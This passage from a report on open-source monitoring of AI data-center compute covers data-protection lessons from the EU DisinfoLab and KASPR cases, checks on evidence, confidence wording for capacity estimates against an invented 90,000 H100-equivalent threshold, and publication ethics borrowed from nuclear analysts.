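The publication failed the necessity test because EU DisinfoLab had less intrusive options. It could have replaced the account names with codes, deleted the profile descriptions and given access case by case, under a confidentiality agreement. The publication also failed the balancing test. People who tweeted their political views could expect political comment, but not to be listed in a spreadsheet as pro-Russian, which might harm them at work. EU DisinfoLab pointed out that Twitter's terms described posts as public, and that users had chosen their own pseudonyms.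 The authority answered that public data still need a lawful ground, and that EU DisinfoLab had never assessed how easily somebody could link a pseudonym to a person.

The authority also wondered whether a clear explanation of the method would have been enough, without any raw data. That seems doubtful, because a skeptic who thinks the study misclassified an account needs to see that account. Access on request is better, but it lets authors choose their critics. A better option would be to give the full file in confidence to a reviewer whom the critics also accept, and publish a coded version for everyone else.

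Compute monitors face the conflict between transparency and privacy less often, because each row in a table of data centers describes a campus. They can publish the megawatts, image dates and assumed chip efficiency in full. The conflict arises only when an entry relies on personal data, for example when the source for "liquid cooling" is a contractor's profile. The monitor can then publish the entry, mark its source as withheld and let an outside reviewer see the profile.

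### The mosaic effect in contractors' posts

Every tweet in the EU DisinfoLab study was already public, but the users had not published their political labels, which came from combining their tweets, contacts and earlier activity. This is the mosaic effect that OHCHR warns about.

Suppose three contractors at the invented campus have each posted something harmless. A pipefitter writes that she has finished the liquid cooling in the first hall, an electrician posts a dated photograph of his hotel in the nearest town, and a commissioning engineer complains about two more months of night shifts. Anyone who combines these posts with the address on the air permit can conclude that the first hall is nearly ready, that the rest will follow in about two months, and that a crew is on site at night. The analysts would learn roughly when the chips will arrive, but a thief would learn this too, and the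 operator would learn which workers had posted.

A report that names nobody can still identify someone through the details it cites. In an invented example, 400 people within commuting distance of a site list a cooling trade on LinkedIn. Thirty of them mention data centers, four of those mention liquid cooling, and one of the four posted about it in March. If the report cites "a post in March by a contractor who installed liquid cooling", a reader can find the author in a few minutes. If it leaves out the month, four people fit the description, and if it also leaves out liquid cooling, 30 do.

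Before publishing, the analysts could ask a colleague who has not seen the file to spend an hour trying to identify the contractors. If the colleague fails, that would suggest strangers would struggle too. But the operator has the shift lists, so the analysts should assume it can identify anyone whose post they paraphrase closely.

### KASPR and the risk in scraping profiles

KASPR sold a browser extension that gave customers the professional contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited. Its database held about 160 million contacts, according to the CNIL's *Data scraping* (2024). In December 2024 the CNIL fined the company 240,000 euros.

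LinkedIn members can show their contact details to everyone on the site, to their connections and their connections' connections, to their direct connections only, or to nobody else. KASPR collected details that members had left visible to everyone, but also details they had limited to their connections. The CNIL held that collecting the limited details was unlawful, because letting one's connections see a phone number does not authorize a company to collect it. It treated the details visible to everyone as lawfully collected.

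It still found fault with how KASPR handled the openly visible details. The company kept them for five years and restarted that period whenever somebody changed jobs. KASPR told people nothing for four years, then sent them an email in English only. When people asked where it had found their details, it answered "publicly accessible sources", although it knew more.

A compute monitor is unlikely to build a database on this scale, but it could easily make the same mistakes with a small one. An analyst who has worked in the industry may be connected on LinkedIn to some of the contractors and see details that the public can't. A scraper run through that analyst's account will collect those details too, and the spreadsheet will not show which were restricted. The CNIL ordered KASPR to delete the restricted data or, if it could not tell which data were restricted, to use the data only to inform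 everyone concerned that they could object.

CNIL's *Closure of the order issued against KASPR* (2026) records that KASPR chose to delete its whole database and stop collecting data from LinkedIn. CNIL accepted this and waived the penalty of 10,000 euros a day that it had threatened. For a monitor, having to delete years of work because it had mixed lawful and unlawful data could be worse than a fine.

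### A procedure for a small organization

Within about five months of the complaints, EU DisinfoLab had done most of what it should have done before the study. It consulted a specialist lawyer, began an impact assessment, destroyed the disputed data in front of a bailiff, and hired a data-protection officer. By December 2018 it had also written a record of processing and a privacy notice, and set up an email address for requests. The authority counted these steps in its favor, but held against it that it had first sent inspectors undated copies of such documents and only later admitted that none had existed at the time of the study. Monitors should therefore date every document when they write it.

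Before collecting anything, the monitor writes a record of its data processing and an impact assessment. The record lists the purposes, the kinds of people and data, who will receive the data, when the monitor will delete them and how it protects them. Organizations with fewer than 250 staff can sometimes do without a record, but EU DisinfoLab could not, because its data were sensitive. The impact assessment is compulsory only when the risk to people is high. The authority found a high risk in the EU DisinfoLab case because of the number of accounts and the political profiling. Three contractors' notes about cooling would probably fall below that level, but a half-page assessment takes little time and would be useful evidence in a dispute.

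A monitor also needs contracts with its suppliers at the same stage. A company that stores or scrapes personal data on the monitor's instructions is a processor, and the GDPR requires a contract with it. EU DisinfoLab had accepted its suppliers' standard terms online and could not produce a copy, so a monitor should save the terms on the day it accepts them. Volunteers also need written instructions. The authority held Vanderbiest jointly responsible for the study because he had chosen the software, and solely responsible for the files he posted.

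Privacy notices are harder for investigators to give. Someone who obtains personal data from a source other than the person it describes normally has to tell that person within a month, or at first contact if that is earlier. The GDPR lets a controller omit the notice when giving it would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the processing, but the controller must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the notice. Investigators usually stay silent so that the operator doesn't hear of the investigation, and that reason ends with publication. If the analysts still hold notes on the contractors at that point, they should tell the contractors in a language they understand, even where the journalistic exemption removes the duty to notify them.

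Pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes and keeps the key somewhere else, reduces the damage if a file leaks. Encryption matters as much. *Newsletter RGPD/Data Numéro 66* (2025), from the French law firm Derriennic, reports a Spanish case in which burglars stole an unencrypted USB stick. The organization argued that nobody had shown the thieves had read it. The Spanish regulator held that the theft was itself a breach and fined the organization 145,000 euros. A controller normally has 72 hours to report a breach that puts people at risk. EU DisinfoLab did not report the release of its files, and blamed media pressure and threats against its members. A short breach report drafted in advance would help a team under that kind of strain.

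Retention periods should run from a fixed event. A monitor may follow a campus for ten years. If each new satellite image extended the retention period for the whole file, the monitor would repeat KASPR's mistake by keeping the contractors' details all that time.

Finally, somebody has to answer requests from people whose data the monitor holds. A monitor that cannot use the journalistic exemption must normally reply within a month and give all the information it has about its sources. It may still withhold what would harm somebody else. Derriennic describes how Slovenia's regulator upheld a school's refusal to give a child's address to a father under a restraining order. By the same reasoning, the analysts could withhold the neighbor's identity from a director who asked for their own file. Belgium's exemption leaves the right to deletion in place, but under the GDPR that right does not cover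 data a publisher needs to exercise freedom of expression.

The form below is a one-page version for the invented case.

| Heading | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and ground | To find out whether the campus exceeds 90,000 H100-equivalents, and to publish the answer; legitimate interests, with a dated note of the test |
| People and data | Three contractors: trade, date, statement about cooling. Permit signatory: name. Neighbor: name, address, emails. Passers-by: faces and number plates |
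| Likely harm | A contractor loses work; the neighbor gets into a dispute with the operator |
| Decision | Go ahead, but quote no profile and publish none of the neighbor's photographs; the director and an outside adviser sign |
| Notice | General notice on the website; a reply to the neighbor explaining the use of the emails; a message to the contractors on publication if their notes still exist |
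| Suppliers | Cloud storage: processor contract, with a saved copy. Image seller: license only, since the images contain no personal data |
| Codes | C1 to C3 for the contractors; the director keeps the key on a separate encrypted drive |
| Deletion | Nine irrelevant profiles: today. Neighbor's photographs: once an analyst has taken a picture from the public road. Contractors' notes and key: six months after publication, or at the end of any dispute. If the team closes the file without publishing: everything personal, within a month |
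| Breach | The director decides within a day whether to report it; the deadline is 72 hours |
| Requests | One email address, which two people check; reply within a month; never identify the neighbor |

### Facilities first, people only when necessary

The easiest way to meet these duties is to hold less personal data. The nonprofit's public-interest statement already allows information about workers only if nothing else can answer the question. If compute monitors adopted this as a general rule, they would start with buildings, equipment and company documents, and turn to individuals only when that evidence can't answer the question.

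The rule would make estimates somewhat less accurate. The permit's 100 megawatts would support about 118,000 H100-equivalents with recent chips, but only about 59,000 with chips half as efficient. If the analysts concluded from the contractors' posts that the chips deliver at least 950 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the range would narrow to between 95,000 and 118,000, which is above the invented threshold. Without the posts, they might have to report that they can't tell whether the campus exceeds it.

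At most other sites, the same posts would not change the verdict. A 300-megawatt campus would be far above the threshold even with the older chips, and a 50-megawatt campus would be below it even with the newer ones. On these assumptions, evidence about chip efficiency can affect the verdict only for sites between about 76 and 152 megawatts. A monitor that wanted the most precise world total would lose a little precision at every site without such posts, but it could state a wider range instead.

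The loss is also smaller than it looks because profiles are weak evidence. A post about liquid cooling doesn't identify the chip and may describe only one hall out of several, and people exaggerate on LinkedIn. Company documents can often supply the same fact. A job advertisement for technicians to maintain liquid-cooled AI servers is as informative as a technician's profile, and it doesn't describe a particular person. Construction dates also limit which chips an operator could have bought.

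Monitors lose more information under the rule when they are trying to find out who uses the chips, since a tenant can rarely be identified from the building but sometimes can be from employees' profiles. They also lose more in countries without public permits, where a worker's post may be the only trace of what is inside. Coverage of those countries is already thin, and the rule would make the map even less complete there. But workers in those countries often also have the most to fear from exposure, so a monitor should accept the gap.

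"Necessary" needs a definition, or analysts will judge every profile necessary. Before opening a profile, they should write down their current range, the fact they hope to find and how it would change the conclusion. If no plausible answer would move the range across the threshold, they should leave the profile closed. For the invented campus, this test allows the analysts to look at the contractors' profiles but not to search their other accounts for the electrician's hotel.

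The restriction should not cover executives who make public claims about a site, or engineers who knowingly agree to an interview. Unlike the 12 contractors, those engineers have had the chance to refuse. Talking openly to these executives and engineers would recover some of the accuracy lost under the restriction.

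## Checking the evidence and stating how sure it is

The analysts in the invented case have satellite images, an air permit and coded notes on three contractors, and must now decide what this material proves. OHCHR divides the work after collection into preservation, verification and analysis. All three steps help the analysts answer an operator who calls the evidence fake or the reasoning careless. But a compute monitor publishes a number with a margin of error, and none of these steps produces one.

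### Preserving files and calculations

OHCHR recommends keeping an untouched copy of every item and working only on duplicates. An analyst sharpening a satellite image, for example, should edit the duplicate and record the change. OHCHR also cites IT specialists' advice to keep at least three copies on at least two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different place. Because storage decays, someone should periodically recompute the hash values of a few random files and compare them with the original values.

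A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody first computed the hash. If a permit was already forged when analysts downloaded it, the hash will still match. A chain of custody has the same limit, because it records who held a file, not whether its content is true.

Analysts who monitor compute often do not need a full chain of custody. A satellite image's catalog number or a permit's reference number is usually enough, because a skeptic can buy the same image from the seller's archive or get the same permit from the authority. But analysts should record everyone who handles evidence that others may not be able to obtain, such as a neighbor's photographs or a company web page that has since disappeared.

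Monitors also need to preserve their calculations, because an estimate can change even when the evidence files don't. Epoch AI stores each site's power, computing capacity and cost as a series of dated records that show how the site develops. A monitor should also record when it made each estimate and what it assumed. Otherwise a reader who sees a higher figure can't tell whether the site grew or the analysts changed their method.

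### Checking the source, the file and the content

OHCHR splits verification into three checks. In source analysis, investigators examine where an item came from and whether its source has an interest in the outcome. In technical analysis, they look for signs that somebody altered the file. In content analysis, they compare what the item shows with facts they can establish independently, such as the weather on a given day. The table applies the checks to the invented case.

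| Check | Satellite images | Air permit | Neighbor's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Buy directly from the seller | Download from the authority's register; remember that the operator supplied the figures | Ask when the neighbor took them, and whether the neighbor is in a dispute with the operator |
| File | Check the recorded time and the processing history | Look for later amendments | Ask for the original files, which may contain the time and place |
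| Content | Compare the length of the shadows with the stated time, and the buildings with a free image from the same month | Count the generators in the satellite image | Match the roofline and cooling units to the satellite image |

The permit easily passes the source check because it comes from a public authority. But the authority probably copied the number of generators from the operator's application, and an operator may apply for more than it needs now so it can expand later. Epoch AI considers permits a good source for planned backup power but warns that the plans can go out of date. If the satellite image shows only 28 generators, the analysts should report 28 as the present number and the permit's 40 as the planned number.

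OHCHR also warns of circular reporting, in which several sources repeat one original claim. People who monitor AI compute often encounter this. For example, ten news articles about a data center may all take its size from one press release. Estimates by two different researchers are also not independent if both counted the cooling units in the same image.

A compute monitor also needs to check units, which are outside the scope of OHCHR's manual. Nvidia's data sheets usually give a chip's speed "with sparsity", a method of skipping zeros, and that figure is double the one that applies to most work. Chip names can also be ambiguous. A GB200 contains two B200 chips, so an announcement of 50,000 "GB200 chips" could mean 50,000 or 100,000 processors. Epoch AI finds that industry sources that use the GB200 name this way usually mean the smaller number. An analyst who gets either of these wrong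 will be out by a factor of two, even if the source is genuine and the file's hash matches.

### Testing rival explanations

Analysts who keep several hypotheses open, as OHCHR asks, should write down what each one predicts before looking at the next image.

| Explanation | What the analysts should expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI data center with recent chips | Dense cooling equipment; halls completed recently | Few cooling units for the size of the halls |
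| AI data center with older chips | Dense cooling equipment; halls completed earlier | Signs of a recent refit |
| Ordinary cloud computing or storage | Lighter cooling over a large floor area | Cooling as dense as at known AI sites |
| Partly empty campus | Unfinished halls; generators missing from the image | Every cooling unit in place and giving off heat |

The 40 generators make a warehouse very unlikely, but they fit all four explanations in the table, so they don't help the analysts choose one. A count of the cooling units or a thermal image would help. In its guidelines, ObSINT applies the same idea to the finished work. It tells investigators to consider the whole dataset instead of picking the evidence that suits them, and asks peer reviewers to look for alternative explanations.

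### Standards of proof

OHCHR designed its steps for use in trials. An international criminal court generally admits an item of evidence after considering whether it is relevant, how far it helps to prove a disputed fact, and whether it would make the trial less fair. The judges then decide how much weight it deserves. The person who posted a video may be unknown or unable to testify, so the court relies on the record of how the investigator obtained and kept the file.

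International criminal courts usually require proof beyond reasonable doubt because a conviction can send someone to prison. Commissions of inquiry can't imprison anyone, so they can base findings on "reasonable grounds to believe", even when another explanation remains possible. The same evidence may therefore support a commission's finding that soldiers killed civilians but not the conviction of a particular commander.

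Both standards apply to statements that are either true or false, but the computing capacity of a campus is a quantity, and an estimate of it can be wrong by a little or a lot. A monitor therefore needs a range, the chance that the true value lies inside it, and a record of how earlier estimates compared with the truth. Analysts can then use a declaration threshold to turn the quantity into a yes-or-no question and estimate how likely the true figure is to exceed 90,000 H100-equivalents.

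### What 40 generators can prove

Operators usually install spare generators so that a site can run at full load while some are under repair. If up to a quarter of the 40 generators in the invented permit are spares, the load is between 75 and 100 megawatts.

The analysts now need to convert megawatts into computing capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce agreements on AI, treats a 10-megawatt facility as holding about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the campus would hold 75,000 to 100,000. The threshold of 90,000 lies inside this range, so the analysts can't tell from the permit whether the operator breached the agreement.

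The first problem with the rule of thumb of one megawatt per thousand H100-equivalents is that "megawatt" could refer to the whole facility's power or only to its IT power. Backup generators normally supply the cooling and lighting as well as the computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes that a facility's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for others. On that assumption, a load of 75 to 100 megawatts leaves 54 to 83 megawatts for the computing equipment. Applying the rule to IT power would then give 54,000 to 83,000 H100-equivalents, all below the threshold.

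The type of chip matters even more. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of IT power and computing capacity from *Huawei Horinger*, *Google Omaha* and its figures for Colossus 2. It divides power by capacity for each site, then applies each result to the invented campus.

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | MW per thousand | Invented campus, with 54 to 83 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
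| Horinger, now | 81,000 | 170 | 2.1 | 26,000 to 40,000 |
| Omaha, now | 199,000 | 237 | 1.2 | 45,000 to 70,000 |
| Colossus 2, now | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 0.84 | 63,000 to 99,000 |
| Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 904,000 | 395 | 0.44 | 123,000 to 191,000 |

The rule of thumb is roughly right as an average. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, or about 0.7 megawatts per thousand H100 equivalents, perhaps a little more. But a single site can differ from the average by a factor of two or three. Newer chips usually lower the ratio. At Omaha, for example, Epoch AI expects power to grow by two thirds and computing capacity to more than quadruple. At Horinger, however, it projects a rise from 2.1 to 2.5 megawatts per thousand by early 2028.

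An operator could therefore move the invented campus over the threshold by replacing its chips, without a new building or permit, so any estimate based on power needs an expiry date.

The estimate falls if the campus also runs ordinary computing, such as websites, databases and storage, because Epoch AI counts only specialized AI chips. Even at the top of the Colossus 2 range, the invented campus would fall below 90,000 if more than about 9 percent of its IT power served other work. The analysts can't determine that share from overhead images.

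The permit isn't a safe upper limit either, because backup generators may cover much less than the peak load. Epoch AI reports that this is increasingly common at the largest sites. If the generators covered only half the load, every figure in the last column would double.

Electricity records would be of limited help. Epoch AI estimates that data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average. If a public record showed that the campus drew an average of 60 megawatts, analysts would infer a capacity of 75 to 100 megawatts, which is the range they already had.

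These corrections also weaken the case for reading the contractors' profiles. When the analysts counted all 100 megawatts as IT power, evidence of efficient chips was enough to put the campus above the threshold. Once they allow for spares and cooling, the same evidence gives a range of about 51,000 to 99,000. The profiles can no longer settle whether the campus is above the threshold, so the analysts should not read them until they have a better figure for power. They might never have opened the profiles if they had done the arithmetic first.

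### How Epoch AI documents its method and errors

The best way to improve the power figure is to count cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat. Epoch AI publishes the formulas:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness is the ratio of 1.2 or 1.4 given above. Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a relationship it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.

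Epoch AI has compared its estimates with outside figures. A building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and Epoch AI's model uses these details to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water circulation limit in a permit for the towers converts to about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI calls its estimates near-perfect in two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity. In cases where it had some other reference value, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. Epoch AI also estimates that 80 percent of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

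This record is unusually open, but it probably overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing the reference data, so the error on those sites is likely to be smaller than on new ones. Some reference values are also estimates, such as IT power calculated from chip counts. And the comparison can only include sites for which someone has disclosed information. It would be fairer to test the model by publishing estimates for sites whose operators have not yet released figures, then comparing them with the figures when they appear.

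A margin of error can leave out judgment calls and mistakes in identifying equipment. For OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources that put each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. That may be right, but a reader who saw only 147 would not know that the choice involved judgment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because Epoch AI had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A margin of error of a factor of 1.4 doesn't cover that kind of mistake, which might have gone unnoticed if the figure had been plausible.

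Chips are even harder to identify. Epoch AI usually infers their type from records of which company owns which chips, and assumes that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. This works for Google or Microsoft, but it would not work for the invented campus if an unknown tenant rented the halls.

Epoch AI publishes a spreadsheet of its error calculations. For its separate database of GPU clusters, its *Overview* describes how it audits the accuracy of entries and includes a changelog. A small monitor can similarly keep a dated list of what it changed and why.

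### Words for confidence

ObSINT asks for a fixed set of confidence indicators, used consistently. The set should separate how likely a claim is from how good the evidence for it is. Intelligence services already define likelihood in numbers. For example, a 2015 directive to American analysts defines "likely" as a 55 to 80 percent chance and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent.

A monitor can work out how far above a threshold its best estimate must be before it uses each phrase. Suppose the power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, and the analysts think their conversion from power to chips is equally uncertain. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is 1.4 raised to the power of √2, or about 1.6. This is smaller than the 1.96 given by multiplying the factors, because the errors are unlikely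 to both be large and in the same direction. The table gives the results for a threshold of 90,000.

| Wording | Chance that the site exceeds the threshold | Best estimate needed (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly exceeds | Over 95% | Over 166,000 |
| Very likely exceeds | 80 to 95% | 123,000 to 166,000 |
| Probably exceeds | 55 to 80% | 94,000 to 123,000 |
| About as likely as not | 45 to 55% | 86,000 to 94,000 |
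| Probably does not exceed | 20 to 45% | 66,000 to 86,000 |
| Very likely does not exceed | 5 to 20% | 49,000 to 66,000 |
| Almost certainly does not exceed | Under 5% | Under 49,000 |

A monitor with better information about the chips could use a smaller factor. Even so, the table suggests that outsiders can make a firm accusation only about sites well above a threshold. An agreement that relied on open sources alone would in practice have a higher threshold than the one in its text.

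Analysts also need to be able to report "cannot tell". They should say "about as likely as not" only when they have an estimate and it falls near the threshold. If they don't know which chips a site contains and have no basis for guessing, as with the invented campus, they would imply knowledge they lack by giving even odds.

Analysts can give each input one of three labels, depending on the evidence for it. An input is "documented" if a record states it, "inferred" if the analysts calculated it from something they observed, and "assumed" if they took it from other sites. The invented statement below uses all three labels.

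> The campus has a permit for 40 backup generators totaling 100 megawatts (documented). If the generators cover the full load and up to a quarter are spares, the computing equipment can draw 54 to 83 megawatts (inferred). If the chips are like those at other large sites, that power would support 26,000 to 99,000 H100-equivalents (assumed). That number would be lower if part of the campus does ordinary computing and higher if the generators cover only part of the load. The nonprofit cannot tell whether the campus exceeds 90,000 H100-equivalents. A count of the cooling units or the operator's own figures could change this assessment.

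The statement would disappoint a journalist, but a headline figure of 99,000 would look like a finding even though it depends on every favorable assumption being true at once.

### Countries with and without open records

The invented campus attracted attention partly because its generators needed a public permit. The analysts might never have noticed an identical campus in a country that doesn't publish permits. Epoch AI says that whether permits are published varies between local governments in the United States and even more between countries, and that without them it can tell less about a site's future.

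When permits are missing, a map of data centers omits some sites, and its estimates for the others are weaker because they rest on fewer kinds of evidence. The Federation of American Scientists drew most of its guidance on the visual signs of a data center from American sites, so an analyst who relies on it may also overlook buildings that follow other designs.

Epoch AI uses a lower size threshold for sites abroad. This makes its map more useful, but it also makes totals by country easy to misread, because the counts don't all use the same minimum size.

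Comparisons over time have a similar problem, because much of the growth in the hub's total since its launch came from finding and adding sites, which a reader could mistake for construction. The hub's share of the world's AI compute rose from about 15 percent at its launch to 44 percent in September 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the number of sites at 86. The interval around the latest share is also wide. At the central estimate of 46 percent, the world has about 2.2 times as much compute as the hub shows, but at the ends of the interval it has 3.3 times or 1.3 times as much.

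Sales records can help check what a map misses. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. A national total based on sales doesn't show where in the country the chips are, but if it far exceeds the number of chips at mapped sites, a monitor has reason to look for more sites there. Sales records may also omit smuggled chips. H100-equivalents are an imperfect unit for comparing countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses them to estimate China's compute but cautions that operations per second are an incomplete measure.

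Whether satellites can detect a site depends on its size as well as its location. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. A threshold of 90,000 H100-equivalents is well inside the detectable range. With a threshold of 5,000, a satellite survey that found no sites would be very weak evidence, in any country, that there were none.

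A monitor should state this bias next to its results. It can report each country's total as a minimum and explain how it searched. "No site found" should come with one of three explanations: the analysts searched an open register and found nothing, they found no register to search, or they did not look. Otherwise, a government that publishes its permits will appear to have more to hide than one that doesn't. If officials then used the monitor's map to choose sites for inspection, the open country would receive most of the inspections.

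### AI tools and AI-generated images

OHCHR requires investigators to understand the automated processes they use, and either they or the developers must be able to explain those processes in court. It also warns that algorithms, including deep learning, can introduce bias. This guidance predates the widespread use of AI chatbots. A strict reading would now rule out many search tools, because even the developers of a large language model can't fully explain why it returned one document and missed another.

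Compute monitors still use AI tools. When Epoch AI can't find a site in published satellite images, it uses AI tools to search for text about the site, and often gets a more precise address from a permit. It also uses them to find and search local permit databases, with some manual searching and checking.

Using a tool to find permits is easy to defend because a person can open each permit and read it, so how the analyst found it matters little. The risk is that the tool will miss some. The analysts in the invented case could test it by giving it the names of 20 campuses whose permits they already have. If it finds 14, they know that failing to find a permit is weak evidence that none exists. They should run the test separately for each language they work in.

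Analysts should supervise AI tools more closely when the tools produce the numbers. A tool that summarizes a long permit may confuse a generator's electrical output with its heat input, which is much larger, so an analyst should check each figure against the page it came from. If software counts the fans on cooling units, analysts should count the fans themselves in a sample of images, compare the results, and publish the software's error rate. They should not ask a model whether the campus exceeds the threshold, because its answer would be the only evidence they could show a skeptic.

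ObSINT recommends that investigators write a technical document listing the software and scripts they used, with each tool's limitations and biases. For AI tools, the list should include the version, the date, the instructions and the output, because a company may change its model without notice and the same question may get a different answer a month later.

Fake images are a separate problem. The cover of the Berkeley Protocol is a deepfake satellite image that Ahmed Elgamal made with an AI platform. The danger has grown since 2020. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, AI-generated pictures of destroyed aircraft and buildings spread widely on social media.

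A fake satellite image of a data center would be harder to spot than a fake image of an explosion, because data centers are plain and few people know what they should look like. But a satellite image is easy to check against other sources, all of which a forger would have to fake too. Analysts should never measure an image that reached them through social media or an anonymous email. They can buy the same scene from the seller, order another from a different company, and look at free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which are too coarse to show cooling fans but frequent enough to show when a building went up.

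Analysts who monitor AI compute are more likely to mislead themselves, for example by sharpening a blurred image with software that adds detail the camera never recorded. If an analyst counts 24 fans on a chiller in such an image, some of them may not exist, and the error will carry into the power estimate. Analysts can use a sharpened image to illustrate a report if they label it, but they should measure only the version that the seller delivered.

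An operator that dislikes a finding may also claim that a real image is AI-generated. A third party could refute this by using the invoice, the catalog number and the hash of the original file to order the image again and compare.

### Court rules for a group that estimates

A compute monitor should keep untouched originals, hashes, checks of source, file and content, and rival explanations. This takes a small team little effort and protects it against accusations of fabrication.

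Two rules need adapting. A full chain of custody makes sense only for material that nobody else can obtain again, unless the monitor expects a court or an inspection body to use the file. In that case, the monitor should follow OHCHR's stricter version from the start, since nobody can reconstruct missing records later. For AI tools, instead of having to explain how the software works, the monitor should have to show how often it is wrong and have a person check every output that affects the estimate.

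Analysts should report a range and the chance of crossing the threshold instead of applying a single standard of proof. "Reasonable grounds to believe" might still be the standard for questioning the operator. For the hypothetical campus, analysts can ask questions without a finding if they explain honestly why the public evidence leaves the answer open.

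## Deciding what to publish, when to ask for a reply and how to correct

The analysts in the invented case rely mainly on the permit, so they can't tell whether the campus exceeds the threshold. They still have to decide who should see their estimate, and in how much detail. Nuclear analysts have argued about such decisions for years and have written most of the published guidance.

### How nuclear analysts weigh publication

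The Stanley Center's *The Gray Spectrum* (2019), the account of its workshop with Open Nuclear Network, cites a 1987 list of risks from commercial satellite images, drawn up by a research office of the US Congress. The office warned that the images could expose military operations, provoke a foreign government into retaliating, make a crisis harder to manage, supply intelligence to third parties, or start a crisis because somebody misread them. All but the last can happen even when the analysis is accurate.

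Many analysts overlook the harm that publishing could do, according to the Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2021), which draws on interviews with 20 analysts and eight journalists. Most of the analysts used no ethical framework. When asked about ethics, some described how they checked their facts instead. Reviews before publication covered accuracy and legal risk but rarely possible harm. Analysts who worked with a journalist or client often assumed that the other party would think about harm, and the other party could easily assume the same of them.

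*Setting Your Moral Compass*, Hanham's workbook for the Stanley Center, gives a five-step procedure that she adapted from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University.

1. Identify the dilemma, and separate it from questions of law or cost.
2. Get the facts, including who could benefit and who could suffer harm.
3. Weigh the options, which usually go beyond publishing or staying silent.
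4. Test the choice on a trusted peer, or imagine announcing it on television.
5. Act, record how it turned out, and learn from it.

For the third step, Hanham suggests looking at each option from six angles: its balance of good and harm, people's rights, equal treatment, the common good, the character of the person deciding, and care for those affected. These angles can conflict. In one of her exercises, one student argues that publishing treats everybody equally, while another argues that the risk of war outweighs any benefit to the public. Hanham considers both students right, so the steps are more useful to analysts for explaining a decision than for reaching one.

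### Two decisions to withhold

In February 2019, India bombed what it called a terrorist camp in Pakistan and claimed to have destroyed it. According to the Stanley Center's *Talking with Journalists and Analysts about the Ethics of Open Source*, an analyst found satellite evidence that the strike had missed but did not publish it, fearing that it would add to the pressure on the two nuclear-armed countries to escalate.

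Others soon published similar evidence, including Reuters, which released satellite pictures in early March that showed buildings at the site still standing. By then Pakistan had returned a captured Indian pilot and the immediate danger had eased. A short delay would therefore have avoided most of the risk and still let the analyst correct a government's false claim. But nobody could have known in February how quickly the crisis would pass.

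In 2017 North Korea released a series of photographs, including one of a purported warhead. Melissa Hanham estimated the warhead's size from the missile in the background, Kim Jong Un's height and pictures of the room from several angles, but she kept the measurements to herself. Hanham and Shin weigh the risks that publishing them would have helped weapons designers and lent credibility to a North Korean propaganda campaign.

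The photographs were public, so the danger came from what her expertise added to them. Compute monitors also add information when they use pictures of cooling fans to rank the world's largest AI sites, but knowing a campus's capacity doesn't teach anyone to build a weapon. The warhead case therefore shows why investigators should ask what an analysis adds to public material, though it gives little reason to keep compute estimates secret.

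### The five steps and the invented campus

Suppose the analysts buy another satellite image, and it shows cooling for about 110 megawatts of IT power. The generators must then cover only part of the load. The construction dates suggest recent chips. At the ratio for Colossus 2, the campus would hold about 131,000 H100-equivalents. If the errors are as large as the analysts assumed when choosing their confidence wording, it is "very likely" (about an 84 percent chance) that the campus holds more than 90,000.

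The analysts' ethical dilemma is whether to accuse a site that has about a one-in-six chance of being below the threshold or leave governments with a total that is probably wrong. The legal status of the floor plan and the price of the next image are not part of that dilemma.

When the investigators gather the facts, they should note that satellites can't show whether the site has been declared. If the imagined agreement keeps declarations confidential, the operator or its government may already have declared it. "Undeclared" is then the least supported claim in the draft, however good the estimate of the chips. The people with a stake include the guards and technicians on the campus, the residents, the operator, and the other governments in the agreement.

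They could test their choice by asking a colleague from another organization to read the draft as the operator's lawyer would, and someone from the campus's country to check it for local misunderstandings. They could also imagine announcing the choice on television, where "We accused this company before asking whether it had filed a declaration" would sound bad.

After acting, the analysts should write down what they expect to happen and compare it with events six months later. If they expected an inspection and got only hostile press coverage, they should know that before the next case.

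### Five ways to handle the finding

**Full publication** means releasing the estimate, the calculation, the images and the location. It lets skeptics check everything, and it treats the operator like every other company on the map. One analyst who spoke to the Stanley Center had found what looked like an undeclared expansion of Iran's nuclear activities. Officials clearly wanted the analyst to wait, but the analyst published, and inspectors eventually got access to the site. This resembles the invented case, although the inspectors might have got access without the publication.

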